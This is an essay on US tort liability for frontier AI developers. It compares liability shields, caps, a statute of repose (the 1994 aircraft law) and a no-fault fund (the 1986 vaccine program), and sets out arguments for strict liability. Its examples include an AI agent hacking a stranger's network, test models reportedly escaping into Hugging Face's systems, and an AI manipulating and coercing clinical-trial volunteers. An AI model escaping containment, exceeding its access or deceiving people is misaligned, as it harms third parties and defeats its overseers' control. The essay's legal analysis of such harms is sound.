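# Liability Shields and Compensation Funds as Models for Harms from Frontier AI

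## What frontier developers can be sued for, and what could replace lawsuits

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. If one of their systems injures somebody in the United States, that person's main remedy is to sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets people seek money from whoever wrongfully harmed them. Lawmakers can bar or limit such suits, or pay victims from a common fund, and Congress has taken such steps for other industries. A 1994 act ended suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. A 1986 act moved most claims of vaccine injury into a fund that pays without proof of fault. Whether frontier AI should get similar treatment depends partly on what developers already owe under tort law, which is unsettled in late 2026, and partly on how each substitute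 would change what they spend on safety.

Two hypothetical cases help compare the rules. In the agent case, a customer gives a routine job to an AI agent (a model set up to carry out multi-step tasks on its own). The agent breaks into another company's network, which nobody wanted, and causes $20 million in losses. In the epidemic case, criminals use a released model to help cause an epidemic with $50 billion in losses.

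Something like the agent case happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described their actions as unintended in its technical report on the incident. According to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. For those five days, Hugging Face had been harmed but had nobody to sue. One difference from the agent case would matter in court, which is that OpenAI was running the models itself, so no customer stood between the developer and the victim.

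### What a victim has to prove

Most claims start from negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that courts award damages for that kind of injury.

Duty is often easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The hacked company in the agent case can sue even though it is a third party that neither bought nor used the system.

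To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a court looks at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. If a developer skips a test that all its competitors run, that is good evidence for the plaintiff. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. In the agent case, the two sides would argue about what the developer knew of its agents' tendency to work around obstacles, and what testing and monitoring it did. Most of that evidence is in the developer's own files, and the victim normally sees it only if the suit survives an early motion to dismiss.

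Causation is hard to prove in AI cases. The victim has to show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the developer's failure. In the agent case, computer logs might show this if the victim can find out whose agent it was, but often victims can't. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a bank customer whose login details a criminal steals with an AI system's help, and who never learns that AI was involved. Different firms may also have trained, adapted and run the model. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that even a model's creators cannot easily interpret how it reached a decision, which makes it difficult to tie a particular decision to a particular harm.

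Victims in the epidemic case have a worse problem. Suppose the criminals would have a 10% chance of success without the model and a 15% chance with it. The developer has raised the risk by half, but two of every three attacks that succeed with the model would have succeeded without it. No victim can therefore show that the model probably made the difference, and the developer pays nothing. Under the ordinary standard of proof, victims can recover only if the model more than doubles the risk.

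OpenAI has contested causation in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit in which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company answered that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors that began years before he first used it. ThePrint quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objecting that OpenAI also faulted Adam for violating its terms and conditions.

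Causation also depends on what other people did. If a third party misused the product in a way the defendant could not have foreseen, courts tend to treat the misuse as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant from liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developers will have trouble calling serious misuse unforeseeable when their own staff have been warning about it for years. That seems right, but foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from suits over plainly foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability undesirable or unworkable. Courts in different states could easily decide the epidemic case differently.

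OpenAI is using this kind of defence in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The agent case involves a customer rather than a criminal, and the customer and the developer will probably blame each other. The federal anti-hacking statute, which is separate from tort law, raises a similar problem. Writing on Techdirt in August 2026, Mike Masnick described a federal appeals court ruling that a person, never the software agent, does the "accessing" that the statute forbids, which leaves the difficult task of identifying that person.

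The last element, damages, limits what victims can recover. American courts compensate bodily injury and property damage, but they generally refuse to compensate strangers to the defendant for purely financial loss. The hacked company might recover for ruined equipment and perhaps for destroyed data, but get nothing for a week of lost sales. In the epidemic case, the sick and the bereaved have claims, while a restaurant that closed for lack of customers very likely has none. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes cut off liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, and a $50 billion epidemic would give them reason to do so.

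Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. Instead of a breach of duty, the victim has to prove a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, and then causation and damages as before. Lawyers often call product liability strict, meaning that the defendant pays however careful it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer to call it a mixture, stricter in some states than in others. A design claim commonly depends on whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it took care. Plaintiffs can plead both strict liability and negligence. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Raine's parents allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each once as strict liability and once as negligence.

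Outside product liability, strict liability applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Training a model capable of serious cyberattacks might conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they typically stop applying the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. This limit on manufacturers' liability would protect the developer in the epidemic case, where the model was already out in the world, but it would not obviously protect a company whose models escaped from its own test environment.

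### Whether an AI system is a product

Since product liability covers only products, much of the current litigation is about whether software counts as one. When van der Merwe and colleagues were writing in May 2024, courts had decided few cases on the question and had mostly held that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversing with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let most of the suit go forward, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

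Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that courts do not usually regard ideas and expressions as products. The judge therefore treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. A product claim could cover a missing age check, for instance, but not a character's opinions. Later plaintiffs have tried to limit their claims to design defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces the judge's reasoning to earlier suits over social media addiction, in which the platforms had argued that product liability did not apply to them because they were services.

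*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant taking the plaintiff's allegations as true, so nobody has yet proved that the app was defective. It is also a trial court's ruling, and other courts are free to disagree with it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the companies have agreed to settle the case together with similar ones from Colorado, New York and Texas, so a higher court is unlikely to review the ruling. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expected lengthy litigation to follow, with the main legal questions still open. Van der Merwe and colleagues had written two years earlier that the great majority of viable tort claims settle and therefore set no precedent.

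OpenAI is now the main defendant. In February 2026 a California judge consolidated twelve suits over psychological harm and self-harm in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), without ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Two months later a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The case is relevant to frontier AI generally because the mother was a third party, but the judge decided only whether the suit overlapped too much with others in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October, OpenAI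 asked the Florida court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October. KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that, late in the year, families suing in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing a bill such as the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products.

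Until the question is settled, courts need a principle for deciding when to treat AI output as a product. Mark Geistfeld of New York University proposes one in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). He objects that the courts' present approach gives them no way to distinguish an AI companion that allegedly drew a teenager into a fatal dependency from a program that writes short stories, since both produce only words. His test is whether the seller has implied something about the output that a court can check without examining the seller's conduct. A company that markets a companion to adolescents implies that talking to it is reasonably safe, and a court can check that against the conversations, so the companion functions like a product. Nobody implies that a short story is true, so the story program functions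 like a service and is left to negligence law.

Geistfeld's abstract does not discuss the two hypothetical cases, but the test seems to treat them differently. A company that sells an agent for routine office work surely implies that the agent won't break into other people's property, so the agent case looks like a product case. The epidemic case is less clear. If the model gave the criminals accurate information, the developer kept any implied promise that the information would be true, and the victims would need to find an implied promise of safety that extends to strangers. OpenAI's argument about factual information in the Florida suits relies on much the same gap between truth and safety.

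### What could replace lawsuits

A liability shield is any rule that bars or limits suits that tort law would otherwise allow. The simplest is outright immunity, which leaves victims with no claim against the developer, whatever it did. They must then rely on their own insurance or the government for compensation.

A safe harbor gives immunity only to developers who meet stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan or passing an outside audit. In a lawsuit over a hack, the hacked company's lawyers would argue mainly about whether the developer had met those conditions, and much less about whether it had been careful more broadly. How well a safe harbor works depends heavily on who writes the conditions and who checks that developers meet them.

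A liability cap preserves the right to sue but limits damages, either per event or in total. A $10 billion cap would not affect the agent case, but it would leave at least $40 billion of the epidemic victims' losses uncompensated.

A statute of repose ends liability a fixed time after the maker delivers the product, even if the injury has not happened yet. Under a statute of limitations, by contrast, the time limit usually starts when the victim suffers or discovers the injury. If criminals used a four-year-old model to make people ill, a three-year statute of repose would have ended the victims' claims against the developer a year before they fell ill.

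A no-fault fund pays people for covered injuries without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. Claimants still have to show that their injury is covered, which leaves some questions about what caused the injury. The money can come from taxes or from a levy on developers. The levy can be flat or experience-rated, meaning that firms with a record of causing less harm pay less. Legislators also have to decide whether the fund replaces lawsuits or is available alongside them.

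Compulsory insurance requires developers to carry cover so that there is money to pay a judgment. It does not shield them from liability, and by itself it takes nothing away from victims. Lawmakers can combine it with strict liability or with a liability cap. How much cover insurers could sell is a separate question.

Because tort law is state law, a nationwide liability shield requires an act of Congress that overrides state rules (preemption).

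### What each rule does to spending on safety

Tort suits come after the harm, and according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt that anyone could go to court to prevent an AI catastrophe. If tort law helps prevent the epidemic case, then, it does so mainly because developers expect to have to pay for the harm.

Economists have a simple model of that expectation. A developer chooses a level of care, x. Care costs c(x), and the yearly probability of the accident, p(x), falls as care goes up. If the developer would actually pay D after an accident, it chooses x to minimize

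c(x) + p(x)·D

Suppose a developer spends c(x) on a level of care x, harm occurs with probability p(x), and the developer then pays damages D. Its expected cost is c(x) + p(x)·D. The expected cost to everyone, including the developer, is c(x) + p(x)·L, where L is the whole loss. The same level of care minimizes both sums if D equals L. If D is less than L, the developer takes too little care. It stops when another dollar spent on care would reduce its own expected payments by only a dollar, even though that dollar would still reduce the total expected loss by more than a dollar.

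Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion epidemic from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected loss falls by 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year, so the measure gives society a net benefit of $20 million a year. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the $50 million the developer itself would save.

| Rule | Developer's yearly saving | Saving minus cost | Does it buy the measure? |
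|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, developer can pay everything | $50 million | +$20 million | Yes |
| Full liability, developer can pay only $10 billion | $10 million | −$20 million | No |
| No-fault fund with a flat levy | $0 | −$30 million | No |
| No-fault fund with an experience-rated levy that passes on 70% of the saving | $35 million | +$5 million | Yes |

The developer that can pay only $10 billion is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. It loses $10 billion whether the epidemic does $10 billion or $50 billion of damage, and in the second case others bear the remaining $40 billion. The safety measure is worthwhile for the developer only if it has at least $30 billion at stake, because the measure's price is $30 million, or 0.1% of that amount. A legal cap of $10 billion weakens deterrence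 in the same way, even for a company that could pay the full $50 billion. The problem hardly arises in the agent case, because any frontier developer can pay $20 million.

D is also lower when victims have trouble proving their case. If victims of the epidemic would win in court only half the time, a fully solvent developer expects the measure to save it $25 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer turns it down. The measure breaks even only if the developer has a 60% chance of having to pay, which looks high given how hard it would be for victims to prove causation. Even if the law makes developers fully liable, they may therefore expect to pay much less than the model assumes under full liability.

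These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, if courts would consider it careless to omit the measure, a developer that buys it escapes liability altogether and so avoids the entire 0.2% risk of paying. The stake that makes the purchase worthwhile then drops from $30 billion to $15 billion. A safe harbor that lists the measure among its conditions has the same effect. The developer with $10 billion still declines, because it would spend $30 million to avoid an expected payment of $20 million.

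Under a flat levy, the developer pays the same whatever it does. This creates moral hazard, meaning that the developer takes less care because someone else bears the loss. A real company would have other reasons for caution that the model leaves out, such as its reputation, its regulators and its staff's scruples. Experience rating restores some of the financial incentive, but here it has to pass on at least 60% of the saving before the developer buys the safety measure. The saving is also hard to observe, because at a risk of 0.2% a year the epidemic happens about once in 500 years. A developer that has halved the risk will have the same clean record as one that has done nothing, so a fund or insurer would have to set its price by inspecting safety practices, long before there were any claims.

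## How the small-aircraft law and the vaccine law work

Congress has already tried two of these substitutes for lawsuits. Its 1994 law on small aircraft is a statute of repose, and its 1986 law on vaccines combines a no-fault fund with a liability shield. Congress passed both amid fears that lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Both laws still allow quite a few lawsuits. Their exceptions matter for AI because they determine whether bystanders can sue and whether companies that hide information from a regulator keep their protection.

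### The aircraft law

The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* is about two pages long, and Congress has never amended it. Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, welcomed it on signing as a way to bring growth back to the industry. If an aircraft is more than 18 years old when an accident happens, nobody can sue its manufacturer for death, injury or property damage, however careless the manufacturer was, unless an exception applies. Victims of a crash in the aircraft's 17th year can sue, provided they meet their state's ordinary filing deadline.

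The law covers aircraft that had room for fewer than 20 passengers when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified them. It does not cover an aircraft that was flying a scheduled passenger service when it crashed. For example, it covers a 19-seat turboprop on a private charter but not the same aircraft on an airline's daily route.

The 18 years start when the manufacturer delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or lessee, or to a dealer. Later sales do not restart the period. When a mechanic replaces or adds a part, a separate 18-year period starts for that part on the day the work is finished. This period applies only to claims that the new part caused the accident, so a plaintiff can't use a recently replaced fuel pump to revive an expired claim about the original wing. An aircraft that has been flying for 40 years may have dozens of parts still within their own 18-year periods.

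The law protects a company only "in its capacity as a manufacturer". If the manufacturer also serviced the aircraft, victims can still sue it for careless servicing. The law does not protect pilots, owners or mechanics.

Under one of the four exceptions, a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly misled the FAA about the aircraft, or concealed or withheld information that it had to give the agency. The information must be relevant to the aircraft's performance, maintenance or operation, and it must have a causal link to the harm. The claimant must also set out the specific facts in the complaint, normally before seeing any of the company's files. This is hard to do because the evidence of concealment is likely to be in those files.

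Patients can sue if they were aboard to receive treatment for a medical or other emergency, but the wording does not cover the pilot or a nurse caring for the patient. People who were not aboard can sue for their injuries. If the manufacturer gave a written warranty that is still in force, the holder can enforce it after the 18 years are up.

Suppose a manufacturer delivers a four-seat aircraft in 1975 and a mechanic fits a new engine part in 1990. In 1995 the aircraft crashes, injuring a passenger and a woman on the ground. The 18-year period for suing over the original aircraft ended in 1993, but the period for the new part runs until 2008. If the part caused the crash, both victims can sue the company that made it. If the fuel system's original design caused it, the passenger cannot sue the aircraft's manufacturer unless he can prove concealment or fits one of the other exceptions. The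 federal law does not bar the woman's claim, because she was not aboard, but she must still prove her case under state law, and a state's own statute of repose could defeat it.

The exception for people outside the aircraft covers only claims for a person's "injury or death", whereas the general ban also covers property damage. On a literal reading, a man whose house burns down in the crash while he is at work cannot sue the manufacturer of an old aircraft, although his injured neighbour can. If Congress copied this wording into an AI law, people who fell ill in the epidemic case would keep their claims after the time limit, but the hacked company in the agent case might lose its claim because nobody was hurt.

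The aircraft law overrides state law only where a state would allow a suit after the 18 years. It creates no new right to sue, and states can set shorter limits. It took effect when Clinton signed it on 17 August 1994. Suits already filed could continue, but someone hurt that July in an aircraft past the 18-year limit lost the claim if they had not yet sued. Congress gave such people nothing in exchange. The law has no compensation fund or levy, and it does not require manufacturers to take any safety measures in return for their protection.

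### The vaccine program

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, now part of the *Public Health Service Act*, instead set up the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and required most people injured by vaccines to go through it before suing. Under the U.S. Code's *Petitions for compensation*, a court must dismiss a suit for more than $1,000 against a vaccine's manufacturer, or against whoever gave the injection, if the injured person has not first taken a petition through the program. If the person then files a petition within a year of the dismissal, the program treats the date of the dismissed lawsuit as the petition's filing date.

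The petition names the Secretary of Health and Human Services as the opposing party, so the manufacturer is not a party. A special master decides the case. Special masters are officers of the US Court of Federal Claims who act much like judges, and the law allows only eight of them, according to *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

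The program covers 16 vaccines. To add another, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention must recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women, the Secretary must list it, and Congress must tax it. COVID-19 vaccines have the recommendation, but Congress has not taxed them, so people injured by them must use a separate federal program that pays less and requires stronger proof, as *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains.

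An injury qualifies only if its effects lasted more than six months, led to both a hospital stay and surgery, or caused death. An injured person has three years from the first symptom to file a petition. A family has two years from a death, and no more than four from the first symptom of the injury that led to it. A claimant who misses the deadline can lose the lawsuit as well. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against three people suing Merck over its Gardasil vaccine because they had filed their petitions too late, according to *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

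### Proving that a vaccine caused the injury

Petitioners must show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless or that the vaccine was defective. The easiest way to show causation is to use the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists certain injuries for each vaccine and a period within which the first symptom must appear. The original 1986 table, for example, listed encephalopathy (a disorder of the brain) if it began within three days of a whooping-cough vaccine or 15 days of a measles vaccine. If the petitioner's injury and timing match an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause.

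The government can rebut the presumption by proving that something else more likely than not caused the illness. It must name that cause, because Congress excluded any "idiopathic, unexplained, unknown, hypothetical, or undocumentable" factor. When nobody can tell what made a child ill, the family therefore wins if the illness is listed in the table and usually loses if it is not.

This makes the contents of the table very important, and the Secretary can change them by regulation. The Secretary must first consult an advisory commission, whose members include doctors, lawyers for both sides and representatives of injured children, and must allow 180 days for public comment. These decisions can still change with elections. Shoulder injuries from badly placed injections were added to the table in 2017. A rule removing them was published in January 2021, during a change of administration, and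 the Secretary later rescinded it.

Someone whose injury is not on the table, or began outside the listed period, has to prove causation. Courts ask for a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, known as the *Althen* factors after the case that set them out. The Congressional Research Service considers meeting them much less burdensome than bringing an ordinary tort suit, mainly because fault is irrelevant. But the petitioner must still show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, and victims in the epidemic case cannot meet that standard. A no-fault fund would help them only if it had something like the table, which would require officials to decide in advance which harms to attribute to AI models.

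### What the program pays, and who funds it

A successful petitioner receives the cost of past and future medical care, rehabilitation and custodial care, except for anything that insurance or another public program covers. The award also replaces lost earnings. For someone injured as a child, the program bases this amount on the average wage of private-sector workers outside farming, less taxes and the cost of health insurance. It pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 to the estate if the person died. It does not pay the punitive damages that courts sometimes award.

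The program pays reasonable lawyers' fees on top of the award. It can pay them even when the petitioner loses, as long as the petition was filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis. In return, lawyers may not charge their clients anything more. In an ordinary injury suit, the lawyer typically takes a share of the damages and earns nothing from a loss, which makes small or doubtful claims hard to bring. The program sometimes refuses to pay fees. In *Stratton*, the chief special master denied them to a lawyer who had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions so that his clients could sue.

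A trust fund pays for awards and fees. Manufacturers pay into it through an excise tax of 75 cents on each dose of a covered vaccine. Congress separately pays for the special masters, the government's lawyers and its medical reviewers. Because the tax is flat, it gives manufacturers no reason to make their vaccines safer.

The procedure also reveals less about manufacturers than a lawsuit would. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other through a process called discovery. Under a provision cited in *Strong Medicine* (Roller, 2013), the procedure allows only the discovery that the special master requires. The special master can demand testimony and documents from anyone, but seldom has a reason to ask what the manufacturer knew, because fault doesn't matter.

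### Refusing the award, and *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

The program does not replace lawsuits entirely. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to bring actions*, a petitioner has 90 days after the final judgment to accept it or reject it and sue. Anyone who does nothing has accepted. A petitioner who rejects an award loses the money, whatever happens in court. Petitioners can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days, or the court has not entered judgment within 420, not counting periods when the case is on hold. A House committee report that Roller quotes acknowledged that people could still sue, but said the system was "intended to lessen the number of lawsuits against manufacturers".

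A petitioner who does sue has a harder case than an ordinary plaintiff. State law governs the suit, but the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility* adds protections for manufacturers. Manufacturers have no duty to warn patients directly. If they complied with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, the court presumes that their warnings were adequate. The plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by showing that the company wrongfully withheld information from the government, or with clear and convincing evidence that it was careless. A company that complied also owes no punitive damages unless it committed fraud, withheld information or otherwise broke the law. Neither side can tell the jury about the injury table or the special master's findings.

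The most important protection is that manufacturers are not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. For years, courts disagreed about whether side effects were "unavoidable" if the manufacturer could have sold a safer vaccine. The Georgia Supreme Court reasoned that they were not, and made manufacturers show, case by case, that no safer design would have prevented the injury. A federal appeals court held instead that the law barred every design claim, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Supreme Court Rules That Federal Vaccine Law Preempts All Design-Defect Claims*. The Chamber had filed a brief on the manufacturer's side.

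The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* in February 2011. Hannah Bruesewitz had suffered seizures and developmental delays after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, according to ABA Journal's *Vaccine Design Defect Claims in State Courts Are Pre-Empted by Federal Law*. After their claim in the program failed, her parents sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, for strict liability and negligence in the vaccine's design. The trial court found that federal law preempted both claims, according to *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review.

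The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, relied on the wording of the Act. He reasoned that a manufacturer can always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine, so if a different design counted as a way of avoiding it, no side effect would be unavoidable and the Act's protection would never apply. The provision also mentions preparation and warnings but not design. Scalia concluded that if a manufacturer makes a vaccine properly and gives proper warnings, the law treats any remaining side effects as unavoidable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought that manufacturers should have to prove unavoidability in each case. Otherwise, she objected, nobody would ensure that manufacturers kept their designs up to date with the science.

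After *Bruesewitz*, plaintiffs can still bring two main kinds of claim against vaccine manufacturers. They can allege that something went wrong in making a particular batch, or that the warnings were inadequate. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil since 2022, most of them after going through the program. For AI, though, the loss of design claims would be severe, because a law with the same wording would end those claims in suits like *Garcia* and *Raine* and leave plaintiffs to argue mostly about warnings.

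### One claim from petition to payment

Suppose an electrician gets a flu shot at a pharmacy in January 2026, and the pharmacist puts the needle in too high. By the next day he has severe shoulder pain, and eight months later he still can't work overhead. He has until January 2029 to file a petition. His lawyer gathers the vaccination record and his medical records from before and after the injection, files the petition with the Court of Federal Claims and serves it on the Secretary. The chief special master assigns the case to a special master.

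Medical reviewers at the Department of Health and Human Services then check the records. The Justice Department, which represents the Secretary, is supposed to file a report with the government's position within 90 days, although special masters often extend this deadline. The table lists shoulder injuries, so if the symptoms and timing match, the government will probably not contest causation. If his records mention shoulder pain from before the injection, it probably will, and the special master may hold a hearing with medical experts. The two sides can settle at any stage without the government conceding that the vaccine caused the injury.

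Say the electrician wins. The special master awards him $10,000 for treatment that his insurance did not cover, $35,000 for lost earnings and $75,000 for pain and suffering, a total of $120,000. The fund pays his lawyer separately. Either side has 30 days to ask the Court of Federal Claims to review the decision, and 60 days after that court's judgment to appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. If neither does so, the judgment becomes final and the electrician has 90 days to make his choice.

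If he accepts, the trust fund pays him the $120,000, normally as a lump sum, and he can no longer sue the pharmacist or the manufacturer. If he refuses, he gets nothing from the fund. A suit against the manufacturer would be unlikely to succeed, because nothing was wrong with the vaccine. He could sue the pharmacist for negligence, since the rule on unavoidable side effects protects only manufacturers, and a jury might award him more than $120,000 or nothing. Most people would surely take the fund's money. The pharmacist then pays nothing for the injury his mistake caused, and nobody has to determine whether he was careless.

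### The two laws compared

Both laws rely on a regulator that approves products before anyone can sell them. The vaccine law also imposes further duties. Manufacturers must keep records on every batch and report within 24 hours if a safety test reveals a substantial danger to the public. Each falsified record carries a civil penalty of up to $100,000. Doctors and manufacturers must report any event on the injury table that follows a vaccination, and the Secretary must promote vaccines that cause fewer and milder reactions. The aircraft law has no equivalent duties, but it punishes concealment more heavily. A manufacturer that hides a relevant fact from the FAA can lose its whole defence, including against claims over the aircraft's design. A vaccine manufacturer that hides a relevant fact from the FDA loses the presumption that its warnings were adequate and may owe punitive damages, but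 after *Bruesewitz* it still can't be liable for a bad design.

| | Aircraft law (1994) | Vaccine law (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Manufacturers of small aircraft and their parts | Manufacturers of 16 vaccines, and the people who give them |
| Against whose claims | Mainly those of people aboard, and of owners of damaged property | Those of people with serious vaccine injuries, who must use the program before suing; nobody can sue a manufacturer over a vaccine's design |
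| For how long | Permanently, starting 18 years after delivery; each new part has its own 18 years | Permanently, starting with the first dose sold |
| Who pays for the injury | The victim, unless insurance pays or someone else, such as the pilot or mechanic, is liable | A trust fund, from a tax of 75 cents a dose |
| Which regulator stands behind it | The FAA, which certifies aircraft | The FDA, which licenses vaccines, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which keeps the injury table |

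## The case for keeping developers fully liable

The aircraft and vaccine laws took claims away from injured people. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), law professor Gabriel Weil argues instead for expanding liability for frontier AI, so that developers pay for the harm their systems do to outsiders even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted bills along these lines, and senators from both parties support parts of the idea.

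### Why outsiders need the right to sue

When an AI system harms its users, they can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. The hacked company in the agent case has no such leverage because it never bought anything from the developer. The developer and its customer share the savings from a fast, unsupervised agent, while a stranger bears much of the risk. Weil therefore expects companies to spend too little on protecting strangers unless the law makes them pay for the harm.

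He also thinks developers know best how to reduce the risk. They could change a model's architecture, fund more research into making models do what people intend, or test a model before their own staff start using it widely. A regulator can require only the precautions it knows about, and a company that has met the requirements has little reason to do more. A company that must pay for any harm that occurs gains from every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions not yet invented. The Hugging Face breach supports this point, because safety rules that applied only to public releases would not have covered an escape during testing.

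Weil also favors liability because it can work while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators need some agreement about the danger before they can pass strict safety rules, whereas courts deal with injuries that have already happened, so the developer of a harmless system pays nothing. But how much liability deters a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. If its executives wrongly believe that their model could never help cause an epidemic, the prospect of a $50 billion judgment will hardly affect their plans.

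### Why Weil wants strict liability

On this view, negligence law is inadequate because courts ask narrow questions about care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released the model at all. If someone then bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run an enormous internet scam, the developer probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

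Suppose a developer has run every standard test on a new model. Releasing it now would earn $100 million but expose strangers to expected losses of $150 million, and waiting a year for better safeguards would remove most of that risk. If courts accept the standard tests as reasonable care, the developer owes nothing for those losses and releases the model. Under strict liability it expects to lose $50 million by releasing now, so it waits.

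Weil argues that building powerful systems that nobody fully understands should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and so carry strict liability. Courts could decide this, but they rarely add to the list of such activities, so his allies have turned to legislatures.

In a letter about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, Anthropic suggested a milder rule under which a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to the harm. Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough. Anthropic described them in the letter as a subject of original research, and a developer could follow all of them and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

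Strict liability might also stop some useful releases. Weil replies that if a model does more good than harm, the developer and its customers can pay for the harm and still be better off. This is true only if they collect most of the benefits. If a model helps one company invent a treatment and its rivals copy it, the developer earns nothing from the copies but still owes for all the harm. Full liability could then stop a worthwhile release, although it is disputed how often lawsuits have this effect.

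### Making near misses pay for catastrophes

Strict liability does not fully deter a judgment-proof developer, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the courts. Weil wants to fill this gap with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. When an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the harm and for the uninsurable risk it took.

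His example is an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Nobody at the company wanted this. The injured volunteers can sue for ordinary damages, but their case is also evidence that the system deceives and coerces people when it meets an obstacle. A more capable system with the same tendency might do far more harm.

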